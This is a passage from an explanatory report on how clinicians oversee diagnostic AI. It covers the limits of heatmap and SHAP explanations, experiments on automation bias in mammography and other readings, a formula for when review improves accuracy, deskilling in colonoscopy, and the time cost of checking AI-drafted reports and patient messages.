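Here *A*₁ is the first grid's value at that location and *w*₁ is that grid's weight. The software stretches the result over the original picture and adds colour.

The heatmap shows where in the image the network responded, but not which feature it responded to. If the thyroid nodule glows red, the network may have picked up an irregular margin, or the measuring marks a technician placed at its edge. The endocrinologist would see the same red patch in both cases and might take it as confirmation that the software had found something wrong with the nodule.

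Heatmaps can also miss the relevant place altogether. Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, review a test that compared heatmaps with boxes that radiologists had drawn around lesions in breast X-rays. The heatmap's hottest point fell inside the box 41% of the time with Grad-CAM, and 30% and 35% of the time with two related methods. These rates were hardly better when the network had correctly detected a cancer. Either the heatmaps misrepresented what the network used, or the network was getting the right answer partly from tissue outside the lesion, and a radiologist looking at one heatmap cannot tell which.

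Risk scores are usually explained with a list of influential variables. A common method called SHAP divides the score among the variables according to how much each one changes the estimate when added to the others, averaged over every order in which they could be added. Suppose a sepsis model uses two variables, heart rate and blood lactate, a marker of poor circulation. Its average risk estimate is 10%, and its estimate for one patient is 30%. With only the patient's lactate, it would estimate 20%. With only the heart rate, it would estimate 14%. Lactate therefore adds 10 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, an average of 13. Heart rate adds 4 or 10, an average of 7. The nurse sees "lactate +13, heart rate +7", which adds up to the 20-point difference between the patient's estimate and the average.

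The arithmetic is correct, but the list doesn't show that the two readings raise the risk more together than separately. The contributions also describe the model's estimate, not the causes of the illness, so the nurse can't conclude that lowering the heart rate would make the patient safer. Because most models can't run with a value missing, SHAP fills the gap with values from other patients, which can create combinations that no real patient would have.

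LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the opaque model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula may match the model poorly for this patient, and the doctor then gets a clear but wrong explanation of how the model reached its answer. If the formula matched the model for every patient, the hospital could use the formula instead.

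Durán and Jongsma think that methods for interpreting a model only move the problem, because a doctor who cannot check the model usually cannot check the method either, and so has no good grounds for believing the appealing picture it produces. They still accept that transparency can contribute to the evidence that a system is reliable. A similar doubt applies to the written reasons a language model gives for a diagnosis, since the model generates them in the same way as the diagnosis and they need not describe how it reached that diagnosis.

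An imperfect explanation could still be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a system, help clinicians justify decisions, and increase the accuracy of clinicians and AI working together. The claim about accuracy is the easiest to test.

### What happened when clinicians saw explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. Doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read about patients with acute respiratory failure. They used the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. They assessed two cases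 unaided, then others with AI predictions from either a standard model or a systematically biased one. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an image-based explanation with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives these figures for their accuracy with AI:

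| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Explanations recovered about 2 of those points, which was not statistically significant. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit, but clinicians who saw explanations of the biased model still did much worse than they had with no AI. Explanations may have helped so little because two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographic characteristics, so they may not have known what to look for. With the standard model, predictions and explanations together raised accuracy by 4.4 points over unaided diagnosis, and explanations accounted for only 1.5 of those points.

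Breast radiologists benefited more in an experiment published in 2026. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six of them read 200 mammograms under three conditions: unaided, with an AI rating, and with the rating plus a Grad-CAM heatmap. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved 30% of the AI's ratings up or down by one category on a standard scale of suspicion, creating errors that were large enough to matter but still plausible.

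AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when radiologists saw the altered AI rating before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (18%) with them. When they read the mammogram first and then saw the altered rating, they wrongly changed their minds in 34% of readings without heatmaps and 17% with them. Even the most experienced radiologists made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases with heatmaps. After statistical adjustment, heatmaps reduced the odds of following the AI's error by 44%, a smaller effect than the raw counts suggest.

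The experiment had only six readers at one centre and needs repeating before a hospital relies on it. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, and the AI was wrong much more often than a product on the market should be. The radiologists also used heatmaps last, at least a month after a session in which the AI had often been wrong, and when they had already read the mammograms twice. Some of the improvement may have come from greater suspicion of the AI or familiarity with the mammograms, and the design cannot separate this from the effect of the heatmaps.

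Other comparisons of AI with and without explanations have also had mixed results. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Those who saw explanations scored 83.8% on a measure that gives equal weight to patients with and without lesions, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's output. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. But the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

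Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation. According to RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant. The advice was correct in six cases and wrong in two. Some physicians saw local explanations, which were boxes around the areas that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw global explanations, which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the same diagnosis from earlier cases.

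When the advice was correct, physicians reached the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images, so boxes roughly halved the false override rate, from 14.7% to 7.2%. When the advice was wrong, physicians reached the right diagnosis only 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with comparison images. This small difference in catch rates could easily be due to chance, since each physician saw only two wrong outputs.

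Across all cases, whether the advice was correct or incorrect, physicians who saw boxes were right about 76% of the time and those who saw comparison images about 71%. The simulated AI was right in 75% of cases, so physicians with boxes did barely better than the AI alone, and physicians with comparison images did worse. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it does not show whether either kind was better than none.

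Physicians also agreed with the AI faster when they saw boxes, whether or not the advice was right. Yet they did not rate this advice as significantly more useful, or feel significantly more confident in their diagnoses. The explanation influenced them without their noticing, which is a reason to be wary of surveys that ask clinicians what helps them. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026), 79% of the 57 acute-care clinicians surveyed agreed that understanding an AI's output increases their trust, but more trust is an improvement only if the output is reliable.

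### Why explanations helped in some experiments

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier research that explanations reduce overreliance only when they make the output easier to check. This explains much of the difference between the experiments. A heatmap on a mammogram directs breast radiologists to a spot they are trained to judge. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had a harder task because they had to combine the X-ray with symptoms and laboratory results. A coloured patch on a lung does little to help them tell whether the cause is pneumonia or heart failure.

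In the mammogram experiment, the researchers created the errors by altering the AI's ratings after the model had produced them. If the heatmaps still reflected the model's original calculation, they may sometimes have conflicted with the altered ratings and revealed the errors. A genuine error would offer no such clue, because the rating and the heatmap would come from the same faulty calculation. Heatmaps may therefore be less useful for catching a real product's mistakes.

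Clinicians may still not check an output that has been made easier to check. In Prinster and Mahmood's experiment, physicians spent about 19 seconds on advice that came with a box marking a specific area, compared with about 23 seconds on advice without one. Some may have taken the box as a reason to stop looking.

An explanation may also help with only part of a decision. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists used AI to assess how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions but not how the AI had derived a cancer stage from them. A thyroid heatmap would have the same limitation if the software located the nodule correctly but misjudged it.

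### What a reviewer can know about an opaque system

None of these experiments shows that clinicians need to see a system's reasons in order to review it, or that current explanations reliably reveal them. Bjelogrlic and colleagues also held workshops with staff, patients and students at Geneva University Hospitals. The participants, who had volunteered, ranked human review of automated decisions above every other form of transparency. But the reviewer still needs some basis for disagreeing with the system. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, recommends asking about a tool much as they would about any other medical evidence. A clinician can learn the following without seeing inside the model:

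- **Intended use.** This covers the decision that the tool should inform, the patients it is for, and exactly what it predicts. In the pneumonia example, the crucial fact was that the network predicted deaths among patients who had received the usual treatment.
- **Tested population.** The clinician needs to know where the test patients came from and how many had the disease. In the earlier thyroid example, where 5% of nodules were cancers, about 19% of flagged nodules were malignant. In a test set where half of the nodules are cancers, the figure would be about 82%, although the software is the same.
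- **Error rates by subgroup.** Separate figures for cysts and solid nodules, or for different scanners, can reveal weaknesses that the average hides. The number of cases matters as well. If the software was right about 18 of 20 cysts, its true accuracy for cysts could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.
- **Known failures.** These include conditions that mislead the system, such as a poor image or an unusual type of nodule, and the harm that follows from each kind of mistake.
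- **Stated confidence.** Some systems report how sure they are of each output. The figure is useful only if it is calibrated, which means that outputs with a stated confidence of 80% turn out to be right about 80% of the time. The simulated assistant in Prinster and Mahmood's experiment displayed random figures between 65% and 94%, so the experiment says little about whether a calibrated figure would help.

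The first four describe how the system performs in general or in groups of patients. Stated confidence is the only one that changes with the individual output, so it comes closest to alerting a doctor to an exception. But stated confidence that is well calibrated on average may still be wrong for an unusual group, and the system may report just as much confidence for a kind of patient missing from its training data.

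The endocrinologist has to apply this knowledge to the patient. If the software often flags cysts by mistake and the ultrasound shows a typical cyst, the endocrinologist has good reason to doubt the flag, even without knowing how the software produced it. If nobody has tested the software on the patient's kind of nodule, the published error rates offer little guidance, and the endocrinologist should rely more on the examination.

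## How clinicians catch AI errors, and why they miss them

An endocrinologist who rejects the software's flag may be correcting a mistake or making a new one. Review improves results only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, which depends on both the software's accuracy and the reviewers' skill.

### When review raises accuracy

Suppose that an AI system is right in a share *a* of cases, and that its reviewers have a catch rate *c* and a false override rate *f*. The share of cases that end up right is then:

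accuracy after review = *a* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Without review, this share would be *a*. Review therefore raises accuracy only if reviewers correct more errors, (1 − *a*) × *c*, than they introduce, *a* × *f*. The table applies the formula to 1,000 cases.

| AI alone | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
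| 80% | 40% | 3% | 80 | 24 | 85.6% |
| 95% | 40% | 3% | 20 | 28.5 | 94.15% |
| 95% | 60% | 3% | 30 | 28.5 | 95.15% |
| 95% | 60% | 5% | 30 | 47.5 | 93.25% |

The same doctor improves on the 80% system but makes the 95% system's results slightly worse, because the better system leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to override by mistake. The doctor stops helping once the system's accuracy passes *c* / (*c* + *f*), where *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false override rate. For this doctor, that point is about 93%. With the 95% system, raising the catch rate from 40% to 60% turns the small loss into an even smaller gain. But if the doctor catches more errors only by distrusting every answer a little more, so that the false override rate also rises to 5%, the loss is larger than it was at the 40% catch rate.

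Actual reviewers can be much less accurate than this doctor. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students. Participants diagnosed each ear unaided, then saw the photographs again with diagnoses that the researchers had made up and presented as an AI system's, 18 of them right and 3 wrong. Participants gave the right answer for 83% of the images with correct advice and 25% of those with wrong advice, a false override rate of 17% and a catch rate of 25%. The advice raised their overall accuracy from 64% to 75%, but anyone who had accepted all of it would have scored 86%. At those override and catch rates, review would improve only a system that was right less than about 60% of the time.

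Even without the advice, participants diagnosed the three misleading images correctly only 41% of the time. With it, accuracy fell from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years of experience, and from 35% to 17% among students. Reviewers examining a patient in a clinic may do better, because they can also test whether the eardrum moves, which helps reveal fluid behind it.

Clinicians who keep their own diagnosis when an AI disagrees are often wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images and at first disagreed with the AI in 499. They accepted the AI's recommendation in 79% of these disagreements, and their final diagnosis was nearly always correct. When they rejected it, they were right only 32% of the time. Professors of otology rejected it more often than junior doctors did, but even they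 were right in only 11 of 26 such cases.

Language models have shown the same pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial with GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

The formula treats *c* and *f* as fixed, although people may check a system less closely once it has proved accurate, and the errors that remain in a very good system may be the hardest to spot. It compares review with the AI working alone, so it does not show whether the doctor would have done better without the AI. It also counts all errors equally. The doctor in the second row of the table spoils 28.5 outputs while correcting 20, but the review is still worthwhile if the average corrected error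 would have done more than about 1.4 times as much harm as the average new one. That condition is easy to meet if the corrected errors are missed cancers and the new ones are unnecessary repeat scans.

### Suspicion and discrimination

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse the reviewer's task with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from background noise. Here the signal is a wrong output. The theory separates two qualities that an override rate combines. Langer and colleagues call the first sensitivity, which is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. "Discrimination" is a clearer term here, because in medicine "sensitivity" usually means the share of diseased patients that a test detects. The second is response bias, which is how readily the reviewer overrides, whatever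 their ability.

In the simplest version of the theory, each output causes the reviewer some doubt, and the reviewer overrides it when the doubt passes a threshold. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average, but some correct outputs cause more doubt than some wrong ones. Suppose doubt is normally distributed, with the same standard deviation for correct and wrong outputs. If a reviewer overrides 40% of wrong outputs and 3% of correct ones, the average doubt for the two groups differs by about 1.6 standard deviations.

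A reviewer with this level of discrimination can catch 60% of errors just by lowering the threshold, but the false override rate then rises to about 8.5%, and accuracy with the 95% system falls to about 90%. The reviewer in the last row of the table, with a false override rate of 5%, must discriminate somewhat better than this but still makes the results worse. To catch 60% of errors while wrongly overriding only 3% of correct outputs, a reviewer would need the curves to be about 2.1 standard deviations apart. Warning clinicians that AI makes mistakes may lower their threshold, but it doesn't by itself help them recognise which outputs are mistaken.

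Discrimination also depends on what the reviewer can see. Gaube and colleagues, who describe the monitoring of AI in the same terms, start with whether the person can detect the relevant cues. A badly designed screen, too little viewing time, lapses of attention, low motivation or a lack of training can prevent this.

### Wrong advice about mammograms

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Germany and the Netherlands ran an early experiment on automation bias with AI in breast imaging. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

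The 11 least experienced radiologists chose the right category for almost 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and for less than 20% when it was wrong. Among the five most experienced, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. They caught more than twice the share of errors that the least experienced group did but still missed more than half, and five people are too few for a precise estimate. The drop in accuracy doesn't measure only the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions may also have raised accuracy.

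*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Nottingham experiment that separated these effects by having people read the same mammograms with and without AI. The experiment used a commercial product instead of invented suggestions. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with the AI's marks on the images. Cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it had marked as suspicious.

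Without the AI, the readers detected a median of 71% of the cancers it had missed, but with the AI they detected only 39%. The AI helped them with the healthy women it had falsely marked, raising the median share they correctly cleared from 21% to 39%. The median catch rate with the AI was therefore the same for both kinds of error.

A false AI mark may sometimes help readers see that a mammogram is normal. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false finding when unaided. The AI also marked it, but with scores of only 35 and 10, and the product displayed any region that scored at least 10 out of 100. Just two readers marked a false finding the second time, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

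The eye tracking suggests that readers missed cancers because they searched less. On cancers that the AI hadn't marked correctly, their eyes settled on fewer points, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47. This difference is small and can't show on its own that less searching caused the misses. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that correct AI suggestions left visual search unchanged. But the test included only six normal mammograms that the AI had correctly left unmarked, too few to show whether readers also searched less when there was nothing to find. The readers had also used AI very little before the test, so the result may not apply to people who work with it every day.

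AI can also direct attention to the right place. In an earlier eye-tracking study, which RSNA (2025) publicised, radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas. Both results make sense if radiologists look harder where the AI puts a mark and less hard elsewhere. This helps when the marks are in the right places, but makes radiologists more likely to overlook a cancer the AI has missed.

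Whether patients benefit overall then depends on how often the AI is right. Sánchez cites the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. It did not increase the number of cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which is when many missed cancers would be found. Automation bias may still have affected some readings, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

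Clinicians don't always defer to a machine more than to a person. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examined mammograms assessed by two readers in turn, and found that when the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI as if it came from a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen, and the second readers' scepticism about the AI made up for only part of the lost accuracy.

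### A system that stops working

The mammogram experiments mixed correct and incorrect outputs. Software can also work well for months and then fail, for example after a change in the equipment that supplies its data. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice such a failure. They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

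Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI system. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, which was true of a published system but not of the recommendations they were about to see. Those were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

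Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they listened. The others listened, committed to a classification, and could then revise it after seeing the recommendation. Psychologists call this second approach cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the case before they can rely on the recommendation. The researchers expected this group to catch more errors.

Participants were right for 81% of the first ten recordings, which was worse than the AI's 90%. Their accuracy fell to 58% on the last ten. Every AI recommendation for those ten was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the errors, when guessing would have caught 50%. Those who judged the recordings before seeing the recommendation scored 52% on the last ten, while those who saw the recommendation first scored 65%. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but the experiment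 gives no sign that it helped.

In the group that judged first, unaided accuracy stayed steady throughout. These participants had often reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Their confidence in their own classifications fell even before they saw each recommendation, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI, which dropped from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to question their own judgement instead of the system.

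Deferring to the AI in any single case would have been reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI 96%, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree about a yes-or-no question, the AI will be right in about 86% of cases. A malfunction would show up in how often they disagree. At those accuracies, the doctor should expect to disagree with the AI on about two in ten recordings. If the AI is always wrong, they will disagree on about eight in ten. Doctors who judge each recording separately, without counting disagreements, can miss the malfunction.

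After the experiment, 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. Doctors and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than doctors alone. The participants missed the higher standard in the first block and the lower one in the other three. A real malfunction would probably look different. The decline in the study was fast and always in the same order, and the participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. Sudden total failure ought to be easier to notice than a slow drift, but a doctor on a ward might also see that the patient's condition contradicts the software.

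### When outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors can in principle also discover errors from what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned immediately whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

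The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the correct rating for both groups was 50. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that worked | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
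| | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Drug that did nothing | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians followed the AI's labels in deciding whom to treat, and this shaped the evidence they saw. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, but only about 14 of the others. This difference came entirely from giving the drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients, but it made the AI look right. To discover the mistake, a physician would have had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, and most left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated.

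When the drug was useless, about 21 patients in each group recovered whether or not they were treated. A physician who treated most of the "high sensitivity" patients would see about 16 recover after taking the drug, and could easily credit the drug for all of these recoveries. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality, which is especially likely when patients often recover on their own. Physicians who gave the useless drug more often tended to rate it as more effective.

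These results don't show that AI influences doctors more than a human expert would, because neither experiment included a group whose labels came from one. Members of the public had also made similar mistakes in an earlier version of the study. In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes towards AI did not predict how far they followed its labels. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible, since doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these participants had no prior knowledge of the disease that would help them question the AI. That explains their treatment choices better than their ratings of the useless drug, which they gave after each had seen 60 outcomes.

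Doctors in practice usually have less evidence than these participants did. They may wait months to learn an outcome or never learn it, and they rarely leave similar patients untreated for comparison. A doctor's own experience is therefore a poor way to find out whether an AI system sorts patients correctly.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Researchers have to include many AI errors in an experiment, or participants would see too few to measure a catch rate. The AI was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases and in 28 of the 60 mammograms that Taib and colleagues used. Dangerous errors are rare in real screening because few women have cancer and the AI misses few of those cancers. If 6 of every 1,000 women have cancer and the AI misses a tenth of the cancers, a reader will see a cancer that the AI missed about once in 1,700 mammograms. Someone who reads 100 a day would go more than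 three working weeks between such cases, and if they missed one too, they might not find out for a year or more.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that computer aids in mammography reduce the effect when they are accurate, but that people miss more cancers when the aids are wrong. It also reports that giving searchers false feedback about their error rates could reduce the effect, which suggests that the misses come partly from how people choose to search, not only from what they can see.

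A reviewer who aims for the highest accuracy should also override less often as errors become rarer. When the doctor whose curves are 1.6 standard deviations apart reviews the 95% system, the best possible accuracy is 95.4%. The doctor achieves it by overriding only when almost certain, which catches 16% of errors and wrongly overrides 0.4% of correct outputs. A low catch rate can therefore be the right response to a good system, and does not prove that a reviewer has become careless.

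The best threshold changes if one kind of error is more harmful than the other. If leaving an AI error in place is ten times as harmful as spoiling a correct output, the same doctor should override much more readily, catching about 66% of errors and spoiling about 11% of correct outputs. Accuracy would fall below 88%, but total harm would be about 45% lower than without review. Reviewers who are told only to be accurate, or only to be careful, must guess which threshold the hospital wants.

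Long experience with a reliable system also creates a problem if the system's accuracy changes. Hall cites Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, who warned in an editorial on the Nottingham experiment that even experienced radiologists might overlook such a change after an update to the mammography machine or the AI. A threshold that suited the old version would then be far too high.

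The experiments may overstate or understate how well clinicians catch AI errors. Frequent errors should put participants on their guard, so catch rates could be lower in practice. But they could also be higher, because participants know that no patient will suffer and many of the experiments withheld information that doctors normally have. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, erroneous advice misled physicians even though they had received AI literacy training.

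### Deskilling

To catch an error, a clinician usually needs to be able to do the task unaided. The endocrinologist could question the flag on the thyroid nodule only because they had examined it and recognised a cyst. If regular work with AI weakens this ability (deskilling), clinicians will catch a smaller share of errors over time, even if they remain just as willing to disagree with the AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. AI software watches the video and marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres used the software on some days and not on others,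 so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it once they were used to having it.

Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

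The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons the adjustment did not capture, and busier doctors may have spent less time on each examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, notes that the study did not record how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find.

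With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but one would expect an increase if the software helps. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or perhaps the doctors' own searching had declined by more than the software could make up for. Either explanation fits the study's data. The study also found no change in the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, although there were too few of these to rule out a modest effect.

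Budzyń and colleagues mention another possible explanation for part of the fall, which is that an unusually good few months were followed by ordinary ones. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest declines, which fits this explanation. They still suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That seems more likely than a loss of ability, because these doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience and had used the software for only a few months. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and Taib and colleagues later found much the same with mammograms.

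If the effect is real, trials that compare colonoscopy with and without AI may also exaggerate the software's benefit, because doctors in the comparison group may do worse than they would have before AI arrived. Zhou considers this hard to support without knowing whether those doctors had been using AI.

Later studies have not found lasting harm. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the share of patients in whom a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

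| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after their hospital introduced it. Three years of ordinary practice, however, might have improved the doctors' skills enough to hide some loss.

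The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on the software, since it did not improve their results. A moderate decline among them is also possible, because the confidence interval includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a growth.

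All of these doctors had learned to perform colonoscopy before they used the software. Even those in the less experienced group in Norway had each done at least 100 procedures. The results are therefore weak evidence about trainees who work with AI from the beginning and may never acquire the unaided skill they need to check it.

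## Time, authority and liability

A clinician who can recognise an AI error still needs time to look for it and authority to act on it. They also have to consider who will take the blame if they are wrong. Time, authority and liability depend mostly on hospitals, software companies and courts, so a clinician can't control them through skill or effort alone.

### Time to check

Hospitals often buy AI to save time, but checking its output uses up some of the time saved. Samir Abboud, chief of emergency radiology at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, could write an X-ray report in as little as 75 seconds. Software now drafts the reports and he checks each one in about 45 seconds, according to Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do*. That saves 50 minutes on every 100 reports. Faster reports also help patients, because hundreds may be waiting for a result and any of them could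 be dying. But a radiologist can fully check a draft only by reading the image independently, so it is safest to save time on the writing, not the reading. If a hospital plans its staffing around the 45-second figure, a radiologist who spends another minute on a doubtful image will fall behind.

The savings are less certain when AI drafts replies to patients' online portal messages. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, but cautions that the mental effort of reviewing drafts may offset it. Staff also have to look at drafts they don't use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York City, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the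 80% that staff never answered. If each used draft saves 20 seconds and staff use one draft in five, spending five seconds on each rejected draft cancels the saving.

Clinicians may overestimate how much time AI saves them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts, and measured time savings were inconsistent, yet many clinicians felt less burdened.

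An experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) found that doctors missed most of the serious errors in such drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained a serious error. The errors were a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) mistaken for a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four.

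Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four others must therefore have edited each draft and left the error in, so a hospital can't treat edits as proof of a careful review. Afterwards, 75% of the doctors said the drafts were safe to use. These figures show that a doctor's approval added little protection against these four errors. They don't measure how much harm the drafts did, because doctors who write their own replies also overlook emergencies.

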